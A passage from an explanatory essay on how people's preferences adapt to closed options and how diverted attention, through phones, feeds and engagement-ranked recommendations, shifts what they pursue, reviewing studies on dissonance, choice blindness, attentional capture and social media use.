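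The third study, which Laurin had preregistered, followed 621 Americans from December 2016 until the days after Donald Trump's inauguration. By then, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the shift also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

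In between, Laurin studied smokers in Ontario, which had passed a law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They first reported how much of their smoking they did in those places. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and their answers stayed the same. She asked another 121 two days after it took effect, and they remembered smoking there less than they had first reported.

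The Ontario result suggests that asking people about their past may be an unreliable way to detect adaptation. If people revise their memory of how much an option mattered to them, they will sincerely report that they have lost very little. The nurse might say she was never very keen on medicine, and her old application forms would be better evidence than her recollection.

These shifts appeared within days, and Laurin didn't follow them long enough to tell whether they lasted. They also depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while opinion moved less after the Court legalised same-sex marriage.

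### Does discomfort drive the change?

Elster likened the fox's change of mind to the reduction of dissonance. The main evidence for dissonance has come from a method called *induced compliance*, in which researchers get students to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They tell some students that they are free to refuse, and simply tell the others to start. In theory, only those who felt free have to explain to themselves why they wrote the essay, so they should feel more dissonance and end up liking higher fees more.

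Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on a much larger scale than anyone had before, recruiting 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled the study on a 1983 experiment that had used 30 people and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations, and they added a group who wrote about something neutral.

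| | Free to refuse, essay for the unpopular policy | Told to write, same essay | Free to refuse, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The students who could refuse felt freer, but having the choice made almost no difference to their attitudes (−0.03 standard deviations). Writing the essay had a small effect. Students who argued for the unpopular policy were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable towards it than those who wrote about something else, although on average they still disliked it.

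Writing against one's own view also made people feel more conflicted. This could be dissonance, since Festinger's original theory allowed it to arise without free choice. But among the students who had freely argued against their own view, those who felt more conflicted or uncomfortable liked the policy less afterwards, and statistical analysis did not support the idea that discomfort had produced the change in attitude. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. A defender of dissonance could answer that people who had already changed their minds had less to feel uncomfortable about. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about these results because they hadn't designed the study to track feelings.

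Critics objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so perhaps both groups experienced dissonance. The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom in the same kind of group and had still counted as successes. The team also reviewed 104 earlier experiments, which averaged fewer than 17 people per group. A study would need 86 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and only one came close, with 70.

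Sleegers and colleagues tested only one method, so their results don't refute dissonance theory, and they don't claim to have refuted it. A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, draws on evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription and of hazing in student fraternities. The corrected studies of choice and the experiments on failure still suggest that people revise their evaluations to suit their circumstances. But we should be less sure that they do so to escape an unpleasant feeling, which is the part of his explanation of adaptive preferences that Elster took from Festinger.

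### Happier, but with the same preference

A person can be content without having an adapted preference, although contentment is easy to mistake for one. A study of colostomy patients by Smith, Loewenstein, Jankovic and Ubel shows this. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. Some patients have the operation reversed after a few months, and others live with it for good. The researchers followed both groups for six months. Patients with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives over that time, while those waiting for a reversal did not.

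Patients weren't randomly assigned to permanent colostomies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result looks much like the difference between a certain ban and an avoidable one, since the patients who could still hope for a reversal seem to have found it harder to adapt.

But the patients who settled hadn't come to prefer having a colostomy. In related research, people living with one were about as happy as other people, yet said they would give up some of their remaining years to have a normal bowel again. Anyone who measured only their happiness would conclude that they no longer minded. Asking what they would trade for their old life gets a different answer, and is much closer to what one would have to ask the nurse.

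### Defending a choice one didn't make

All of this assumes that people can report their preferences accurately, even if they get the history wrong. Experiments on *choice blindness* give some reason to doubt that. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On a few occasions they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about a quarter of these swaps at most. The rest of the time they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

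In a later experiment, participants saw the same pairs again after the swaps. They chose the faces they had originally rejected more often than they otherwise would have, and rated those faces as more attractive when they saw each one alone. Chen and Risen's objection has little force here because the researchers decided which choices to swap, and a participant's real choice had shown, if anything, that she preferred the other face. The result is therefore unusually good evidence that believing one has chosen something can change what one prefers. Unlike Brehm's result, it also includes some reversed rankings.

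It also suggests that a fluent explanation is weak evidence about where a preference came from. If the nurse says she lost interest in medicine because of the hours, she may be right. But people can sincerely give such reasons, on the spot, for choices they never made. It is unclear how far this extends to things people care about deeply. A slight preference between two strangers' faces is very shallow, and most people would notice if someone switched their spouse or their religion.

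### From a rating to a life's goal

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and Laurin's surveys covered days or weeks. The nurse wanted to be a doctor for years and stopped wanting it over several months. These studies therefore don't show whether whatever lowers a student's opinion of a lamp by half a point could, given enough time, also remove an ambition. It might, since a career closes off gradually and gives a person many more occasions to adjust.

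One can imagine a better experiment in which a hospital has 40 bursaries for medical school, 200 nurses apply, and the hospital draws lots. A year later, researchers ask the losers whether they would rather be doctors or stay in nursing if both were open to them. Because chance decided who lost, the losers can't differ systematically from the winners in talent or ambition.

It is hard to find a good comparison group for the losers. The winners have spent a year at medical school and may have come to prefer medicine because it is now what they have. If Laurin and colleagues are right about uncertain losses, nurses still waiting for the result would want medicine more because of the wait. So a gap between the losers and either group could come from the comparison group's own adaptation or reactance. Asking everyone before the draw would help, though they would already have some idea of their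 odds. The losers will also have learned about nursing in the meantime, which is a good reason to change one's mind.

Even a clear result would only be an average for the group. If 60 percent of the losers now preferred nursing, compared with 40 percent before the draw, we could conclude that losing had changed some minds, but we couldn't tell which of the contented nurses would have lost interest in medicine anyway.

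## How diverted attention changes what a person pursues

Unlike medicine, the cello remained available to the nurse all year. Why she stopped playing, and why playing eventually stopped being one of her goals, depends on what occupied her attention instead.

*Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* (Pleskac, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes visual attention as the mechanisms that let an organism select information "for prioritized processing". People have to select because they see sharply in only a small part of the visual field and can hold only a few things in mind at once. They select among plans in much the same way. At seven in the evening the nurse could practise, ring her sister, cook or watch videos, but she will seriously consider only one or two of these.

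Pursuing a goal takes repeated attention. To learn a cello suite, the nurse has to keep remembering to practise, usually because something reminds her, such as the sight of the cello case or a free hour after supper. If she is on her phone at the moments when she would have remembered, she can stop practising without ever finding a reason to stop.

The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information "consumes the attention of its recipients", so attention runs short when information is plentiful. James Williams, a former Google strategist turned philosopher, builds on this in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) by comparing abundant information to the video game Tetris, in which players stack falling blocks. Players lose because the blocks fall faster and faster until they can't steer them, not because the supply is endless. Williams thinks the main danger of abundant information is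 likewise that people lose control over what they attend to.

Losing control of attention can interrupt what a person is doing without changing her goal, sway one of her choices, or, over months, change what she wants.

### Interrupting an action

In one of Williams's examples, someone is about to put the kettle on when a game on his phone reminds him that he hasn't played for a few days. The reminder diverts his attention, and he forgets the tea and plays, though he still wants tea. The nurse's first lost evenings were presumably like this. If asked at bedtime, she would have said that she had meant to practise.

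Reward can make a cue draw attention even when the cue is neither useful nor especially conspicuous. The review *Selection history* describes a 2011 experiment in which the psychologists Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis first trained people to find a red or green circle among circles of other colours. One colour usually brought a high reward and the other a low one. The researchers then asked participants to find the odd shape in a display, telling them to ignore colour and that they could no longer earn anything. On half the trials, one of the other shapes had one of the old target colours. People took longer to find the odd shape when the high-reward colour was present than when neither old colour was. The odd shape always stood out more than anything else on the screen, so the old colour didn't slow people down by being more visible.

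People seem to have little direct control over this effect. Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, summarise later experiments in which a distractor's colour signalled how much a participant could earn on that trial. Participants responded more slowly when the colour signalled a high reward, even though slowness could lose them the reward. Some kept looking at the distractor even when they knew that a look could forfeit the money and were trying not to. Researchers have found the effect weeks after training and, in one case, more than a year after.

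The effect also has limits. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis found in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011) that past large rewards made a conspicuous distractor more disruptive, but that this extra disruption faded over several hundred trials. Bachman, Hunter and colleagues report in *Disruptions of Sustained Spatial Attention Can Be Resistant to the Distractor's Prior Reward Associations* (2021) that past rewards may make no difference when people are holding their attention steadily on one place. Researchers also disagree about whether people must notice which colour is rewarded. In some experiments the effect appears in people who can't identify the colour, while in others it appears only in people who can.

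Unlike adaptation on Colburn's account, attention capture doesn't seem to depend on ignorance, since people who knew exactly what was distracting them still looked.

The delays in these experiments last a fraction of a second, and participants nearly always still found the shape. An interruption at home can last much longer, because its source also offers something else to do. Williams writes that people take 23 minutes on average to regain their focus, though he cites no study for the figure. He also argues that people who get frequent notifications learn to interrupt themselves. He had a similar experience at school after putting Tetris on his graphing calculator. Soon he was playing in calculus lessons without having decided to. His grades fell, and he hated how impulsive he had become.

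### Tilting a choice

On other evenings the nurse may have weighed the cello against the phone. Attention can affect that kind of choice too, and the best-known account of how is the *attentional drift-diffusion model*. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, developed it for choices between two snacks.

In the model, a person keeps a running tally that starts at 0. Evidence for the left snack pushes the tally up, and evidence for the right snack pushes it down. She takes the left snack if the tally reaches +1 and the right one if it reaches −1. The tally moves every millisecond, partly at random and partly according to how much she likes each snack, but the snack she isn't looking at counts for less. If *L* and *R* are her ratings of the left and right snacks, the average change per millisecond is:

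- *d* × (*L* − *θ* × *R*) while she looks left
- *d* × (*θ* × *L* − *R*) while she looks right

Here *d* sets the speed, and *θ* (theta) is the share of a snack's value that still counts while she looks at the other one. Where she looks makes no difference if *θ* is 1, and if *θ* is 0, a snack counts only while she is looking at it.

Krajbich and colleagues estimated *d* at 0.0002 and *θ* at 0.3. Suppose a woman rates the crisps on the left 5 and the apple on the right 6. While she looks at the crisps, the tally rises by 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 6), or 0.00064 per millisecond. While she looks at the apple, it changes by 0.0002 × (0.3 × 5 − 6), a fall of 0.0009. If a bright packet keeps drawing her eyes to the crisps, and we ignore the random part, her choice might go like this:

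| She looks at | For (milliseconds) | Change in tally | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 1,000 | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| Apple | 400 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Crisps | 1,125 | +0.72 | 1.00 |

She takes the crisps after two and a half seconds, although she likes the apple more. If she had divided her time equally, the tally would have drifted towards the apple. With these ratings, the tally drifts towards the crisps once they get more than about 58 percent of her looking time. But over two and a half seconds the random part typically shifts the tally by about 1, which is the whole distance from the start to a decision, so where she looks only changes the odds of each choice.

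Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of 39 hungry people. Each person rated 70 foods, chose between 100 pairs while a device tracked their eyes, and then ate one of the foods they had picked. They chose the food they had rated higher 78 percent of the time. Even allowing for the ratings, they tended to choose the food they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last. They looked first at the higher-rated food about half the time, so liking a food didn't seem to affect where they looked first.

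### Does looking cause choosing?

People may also look at something because they have already chosen it. Pleskac and colleagues point out that someone who picks an item by hand reaches towards it just before taking it, and nobody would conclude that the reaching caused the preference.

Krajbich has since helped to show that this explains at least part of the pattern. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalysed data from six food-choice studies, including the original one, and tested two more of the model's predictions. Because the model discounts the unattended snack by a proportion of its value, where people look should matter more when they like both snacks a lot. In the model, moving one's eyes between snacks rated 5 and 6 changes the speed of the tally more than three times as much as moving them between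 snacks rated 1 and 2. But the last look predicted the choice no better when people liked both foods more. The model also implies that when people choose the food they rated lower, they should have looked at it for especially long, because the extra looking helped it to win, but the data didn't show this.

Zylberberg and colleagues then tried a model in which people decide first and look at their choice while their hand is still moving to the button. The model reproduced both results, and it fits the finding that people became even more likely to look at the chosen food just after they pressed the button. But it couldn't explain why a long first look predicted the choice even on trials where people then looked at the other food. The researchers conclude that gaze probably reflects both the making of a decision and its aftermath. *Gaze Amplifies Value in Decision Making*, an earlier analysis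 of six eye-tracking studies, supported the original model's multiplying effect, so specialists haven't settled how attention affects choice.

Controlling what people see tests more directly whether attention affects choice. In one set of experiments, two snacks alternated on a screen for about seven seconds, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. People were 7 percentage points more likely to choose a snack when it was on screen for longer, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was 11 points in a second experiment with neutral or appealing foods, and 10 points with art posters. With foods that people disliked, such as Spam and baby food, they were 7 points less likely to choose the one shown longer. The drift-diffusion model predicts this reversal, because looking at something unpleasant gives its unpleasantness more weight.

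*A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) pooled studies that manipulated attention to one of two options. When researchers gave an option more viewing time, people chose it 54.1 percent of the time (95% confidence interval 52.3 to 56.0), where 50 percent would mean no effect. When researchers controlled which option people looked at last, people chose that option 53.2 percent of the time. Controlling which option they looked at first made no clear difference. These effects are small for a model in which an unattended option loses 70 percent of its value. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the model overestimates this discount because it treats looks that follow a decision as partial causes of it.

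Looking at an option for longer might also just help people see it better. To separate seeing from valuing, Pleskac and colleagues showed two groups the same flickering dots and described them as fish surfacing in two ponds. One group chose a pond to fish in and earned whatever surfaced there next. The other judged which pond had more fish on average. Before the ponds appeared, a red dot sometimes flashed on one side of the screen, and everyone knew it meant nothing. Attention affected choices more in the group choosing where to fish, which suggests that attention makes people value an option more. Better perception probably accounts for some of the effect, since Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found sizeable biases in purely visual judgements.

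The nurse chooses between the cello and the phone every evening, so even a tilt of four percentage points adds up. If she would otherwise have split her evenings equally between them, she would play on about 15 fewer evenings a year. This assumes that results about snack choices made in seconds also apply to hobbies and phones, which they may not. Even if they do, losing 15 evenings wouldn't normally make someone abandon a goal. That would take a stronger pull, or one that grows from one evening to the next.

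### What choices show when people overlook things

The woman who takes the crisps still rates the apple higher, so an economist who inferred her preference from her choice would get it wrong. The inference is even less safe if she never considered the apple. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) worked out what an observer can infer from the choices of a person who picks the best of the options she notices, such as someone who reads only the first page of search results.

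"Revealed Attention" assumes that if a person overlooks an option, taking it away doesn't change which other options she notices. So if she chooses *a* when *b* is available, and removing *b* would change her choice, she must have noticed *b* and preferred *a*. If removing *b* wouldn't change her choice, choosing *a* doesn't directly show that she prefers it to *b*. We can also combine these comparisons: if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she prefers *a* to *c*.

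Suppose the nurse also has a television, and we see what she does on evenings when different things are available:

| Available | What she does |
|---|---|
| Feed, television, cello | Feed |
| Feed, television | Feed |
| Television, cello | Television |
| Feed, cello | Cello |

When all three are available she watches the feed, but if the television breaks she plays the cello, even though she wasn't watching television. The switch shows that she had noticed the television and preferred the feed to it. It doesn't show whether she prefers the feed to the cello, because two explanations fit all four rows. She may like the cello best but overlook it whenever the television is there. Or she may like the feed best and the cello least, but overlook the feed when the cello is the only other option. Someone who relied on ordinary revealed preference would conclude from the first row that she prefers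 the feed to the cello, and from the last row the opposite.

Being cautious about inconsistent choices doesn't solve the problem. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting one option as better for a person than another if she sometimes picks it over the other and never does the reverse. Masatlioglu and colleagues reply with an imagined shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, where there is room for two products. If we call the products cornflakes, oats and muesli, the shop always puts cornflakes and oats in that aisle when it has them, and moves muesli there only when the cornflakes sell out. The shopper never buys muesli while cornflakes are in stock, so by Bernheim and Rangel's rule cornflakes are better for her, even though she never sees the two together.

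The shopper prefers muesli, and her choices reveal this as products sell out. With everything in stock, she buys oats. When the cornflakes sell out, the muesli moves into the first aisle and she buys that instead, which shows that she prefers oats to cornflakes. When the oats sell out too, granola replaces them and she switches to it, which shows that she prefers muesli to oats. Together, these choices show that she prefers muesli to cornflakes.

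This method works only if a person's choices change in revealing ways. If the nurse watched the feed whenever she could, she might love it or she might never think of anything else, and her behaviour would fit either explanation. It also doesn't show why she ignores the cello. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that their assumption about attention holds for people who don't know an option exists as well as for people who sensibly decide it isn't worth considering. They also assume that preferences stay the same, whereas the nurse's seem to have changed.

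### Changing the goal itself

Interruptions and tilted choices explain why the nurse played less, but they don't explain why she stopped wanting to play.

Familiarity may partly explain how diverted attention changes what a person pursues. Pleskac and colleagues note that repeated exposure to something seems to improve people's attitudes to it. Attending to something for another purpose may have the same effect. In *Increased Preference and Value of Consumer Products by Attentional Selection*, participants searched displays of familiar products for an item of a given kind. They then chose between two items of the same kind, and tended to prefer one they had searched for over one they had ignored as a distractor. The corrected versions of Brehm's experiment suggest that choosing something also moderately raises people's opinion of it.

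This suggests how a goal might fade. The nurse watches the feed because a notification interrupted her, and she enjoys it. The enjoyment makes the next notification harder to ignore, and watching night after night makes the feed more familiar and perhaps more appealing. Meanwhile, she gets worse at her instrument, so she enjoys her occasional practice less. Eventually she no longer thinks of herself as someone who plays.

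Each step is plausible, but the supporting experiments lasted minutes and used coloured shapes or supermarket products. Some of the change might also be reasonable. If she plays badly after months away, practising really is less rewarding, and she could be responding to that without having lost her love of the cello.

### Williams's three levels of distraction

Williams writes that social media gradually trained him to put likes and connections ahead of closer relationships. He felt that his values, as well as his plans for the day, were giving way to those built into the technology. He uses the word *pettiness* for pursuing a low-level goal as though it were valuable in itself.

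He extends the idea of attention to cover three "lights" that people can lose. A person's *spotlight* is the attention she needs to do what she wants to do now. Her *starlight* is her ability to steer by her higher goals and values, and so to be who she wants to be. Her *daylight* is the set of capacities, such as reflection and reasoning, that let her define her goals or, in a phrase he takes from Frankfurt, "want what we want to want". The nurse's spotlight fails on a single evening when she meant to practise and didn't. Her starlight fails if she wants to be a musician and a year of such evenings stops her from being one. If the habit also left her unable to think properly about whether she minded, her daylight would have failed too.

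Williams blames much of this on how companies measure success. People have goals such as learning the piano or spending more time with their families. He says product teams usually track time spent, clicks and pages viewed, which nobody sets out to maximise in their own life. He compares the result to a satnav that keeps taking its owner to the wrong address. A driver would throw it out, but people keep using devices that misdirect them in the same way every day.

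Distraction can also serve a political purpose without persuading anyone. Williams cites researchers' estimate that the Chinese government produces 448 million social media posts a year to draw people's attention away from material it dislikes. A reader of those posts can keep all her opinions and still never read the story the government wanted her to miss.

His argument about metrics is a little hasty. A company's measure can differ from its customers' goals and still rise mainly when they get what they want. Shoppers don't aim to raise a supermarket's turnover, for example, but they may still come home with what they wanted. The satnav comparison works only if engagement and people's own goals often diverge, and experiments on phones and feeds are better evidence of whether they do than the wording on a company's dashboard.

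Williams also relies on the regrets of dying people, who often wish they had worked less or told others how they felt. He suggests that this perspective is truly our own, if any is. But a dying person can no longer pursue a career, so by Elster's account of sour grapes we might expect some dying people to value careers less. Their regrets may still be wise, but circumstances have shaped their point of view too.

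Another difficulty is that Williams uses "attention" to cover every capacity by which people steer their lives, which is close to what is usually meant by the will. It is then nearly true by definition that someone who loses her attention loses control of her life. The experiments on interruption and looking time concern attention in the narrow sense, roughly his spotlight, and can't by themselves support a claim about starlight or daylight. Williams offers the three lights as a heuristic and says he isn't making a scientific claim.

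### How neglect differs from adaptation

Adaptation begins when an option closes, whereas diverted attention leaves the option open but keeps the person from considering it. She needn't feel frustrated or think any less of the option. The nurse can go on believing that the cello is the most beautiful instrument there is, while the fox has to persuade himself that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

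Adaptive preferences and diverted attention therefore call for different tests. With medicine, we can ask what the nurse would do if someone paid the fees. She already has a cello, so we could test her interest in it by leaving it out of its case beside the sofa one evening, with her phone in another room. If she plays it happily, she had probably only been overlooking it. If she glances at it and goes to find the phone, her goal has probably changed.

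But putting the cello in front of her also directs her attention, and the experiments on viewing time suggest that this would make her slightly more inclined to play. Any way of asking her will bring something to mind and leave something else out, so a preference can't be inauthentic merely because attention shaped it. Pettigrew treats attention as an acceptable source of preferences.

Neglect can also lead to adaptation. Suppose the nurse had always hoped to join a local amateur orchestra, but during her year of watching videos its last cello place goes to someone else, so the option is now closed to her. If she then decides that amateur orchestras are dreary, she will have adapted to a loss that her own inattention helped cause.

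## What studies of phones and feeds show about captured attention

Suppose the nurse watches her video feed for two hours a night. One observer might conclude that she wants to watch that much, and another that the feed has captured her attention and kept her from the cello. To decide between them, we need to compare her watching with some other sign of what she wants.

Researchers have four main measures. The first is her *use*, the two hours she watches. The second is her *stated wish*, which might be to watch for one hour. The third is her *willingness to pay*, or what she would give up to keep the feed or to get rid of it. The fourth is her *behaviour when offered limits*, meaning whether she restricts her own future use and then keeps to the limit.

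These measures can differ without any of them being wrong. A user might demand $50 to give up a feed for a month because she loves the first half hour, and still wish she stopped there. The $50 doesn't show that she wants every minute of it.

### How watching more can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that online platforms can misread their users when they treat what people watch as a record of what they want. A party host faces the same problem when a guest finishes a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. The guest may love crisps, or he may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, so the host can't tell whether to refill it.

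In their model, a user has impulsive preferences and reflective ones, and the reflective ones count as what she really wants. She watches one video after another. Unlike the drift-diffusion model, which describes a single choice, this one covers a whole session, and it has four variables:

- *v̄* is the average value of a video to her, by her reflective preferences, while she still wants to watch.
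- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one video takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that she still wants more on reflection.
- *p* is the probability that a video appeals to her impulses, so that she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos, and each is worth *v̄* − *W* more to her than the alternative. After that she gets nothing from watching, but she can't leave until a video fails to grip her. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each costs her *W*. So:

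- expected number of videos = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net value = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose a video is worth 2 to the nurse and the same few minutes of cello practice are worth 1. When *q* is 0.9, she wants ten videos. The first three feeds below differ only in how moreish they are. The fourth isn't moreish at all, but it holds her interest for longer, and its *q* is about 0.947.

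| Feed | *p* | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Total watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

If the company replaces the original feed with the very moreish one, she watches almost twice as much and gets a tenth of the value. A company that measures only viewing time can't tell this change from a switch to the more interesting feed, because she watches 19 videos either way. If *p* rises above about 0.91, the net value becomes negative and she stops opening the app. Just before that point, her viewing reaches its highest level, 20 videos, and she gains nothing from it.

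The company in this model wants its users to be happy, but it wrongly assumes that they like whatever they watch. Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping videos may also be more worthwhile. In that case, viewing time and value to users can rise together up to a point.

The model assumes that the reflective preferences are the user's own, and an experiment on viewing time couldn't establish that. In the model, the user also decides on reflection whether to open the app, with an accurate idea of how long she will stay, so on average she never does worse than if she had left the phone alone. The nurse could do worse, because a notification can draw her in before she has thought about whether to open the app.

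### What people say they want to see

If engagement and people's wishes diverge, a ranking system built on engagement should show people things they say they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets based on predictions of what the user would reply to, share or linger over. Participants read both sets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

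Overall, they liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological set by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People's use therefore favoured the algorithm more clearly than their stated preferences did, which only partly supports Williams's comparison with a misdirecting satnav.

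People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so over the years it has helped pick the tweets in the chronological set too, and that set only partly reflects deliberate choice.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets by what each person said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and partisanship, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The original 20 may have included few polite tweets from opponents. Still, the result is a bit discouraging for anyone who expects people's considered wishes to be fairer than their clicks.

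Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to build algorithms that predicted each kind of preference, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. One group got the article the algorithm predicted they would most want to read, another got the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a third got one at random. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who would have turned it down.

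The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions picked different articles. All figures except those in the first row are averages on seven-point scales.

| | Article chosen by actual preference | Article chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Found it enjoyable | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
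| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal-preference algorithm was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal. People enjoyed articles like the scandal story more but had a lower opinion of them. They also said they would pay about 19 percent more per month for the service based on their ideals, though nobody charged them. The experiment covered one article at one sitting, so we can't tell from it whether people would keep using such a service.

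*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) raises a doubt about using stated wishes at all. It cites decades of research in which people often couldn't explain their preferences, because they know what they have intuitively decided but not how. The experiments on choice blindness support this. But the nurse could be bad at explaining why she prefers the cello and still be right that she does, so the objection is stronger against asking people for their reasons than against asking them for a ranking.

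### Platforms that users wish away

What other people do can also make someone's use of social media differ from what she wants. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers about quitting while others stayed, the researchers told students they might later get a randomly chosen cash offer to deactivate an account, but only if their answers implied they would accept it.

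| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to leave while everyone else stayed | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted when other students were also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The first row alone would suggest that students value these apps a good deal, but the last row suggests that the average user would pay to have them gone from campus. Students who didn't use the apps would pay even more. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about Maps for comparison, and only 5 percent of students said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram.

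Answers to the different questions don't match perfectly. About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33 percent would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, the figures were 46 and 57 percent. Perhaps some TikTok users would welcome a month's break if everybody took it, but not want to lose the app for good.

Many of these students probably don't have captured attention, or at least this experiment doesn't show that they do. Among users who wished that everyone would leave, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Suppose a student would rather use Instagram than be the only one of her friends without it, but would rather that nobody used it than that everybody did. These preferences are consistent, as Enoch's point about naming the alternative would suggest. She may open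 the app every evening after careful thought. She dislikes the options that other people's choices have left her, and a time limit on her own phone would do little to change them.

### Letting people limit themselves

A self-control problem is different because the person would choose in advance to spend less time on her phone, whatever her friends do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for this problem in about 2,000 American adults early in the coronavirus pandemic. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day. Forty-two percent said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly everyone else said too much. Those who said too much would ideally have cut their use by 34 percent on average.

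The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Most people could give themselves extra time, but many had to wait between two and 20 minutes for it. Setting limits was voluntary and brought no reward, yet in the last three weeks 78 percent still had limits that would have restricted their phone use at the start. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than people without the limits, a reduction of 16 percent.

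About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone. If the nurse blocked her feed and played a puzzle game instead, she would spend no more time on the cello.

Allcott and colleagues separately offered some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less. After the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. This evidence from several weeks of ordinary phone use supports one step in the account of how interest in the cello might fade, in which each evening on the feed makes the next one more likely.

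Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than double the 22 minutes the limits saved, because in the model each extra session also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits decay and how people respond to prices. The participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The surveys also walked them through setting limits that matched their ideal, and the researchers suspect that simply making limits available would have had a smaller effect.

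### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. About half started at once, and the rest served as a comparison group before starting two weeks later.

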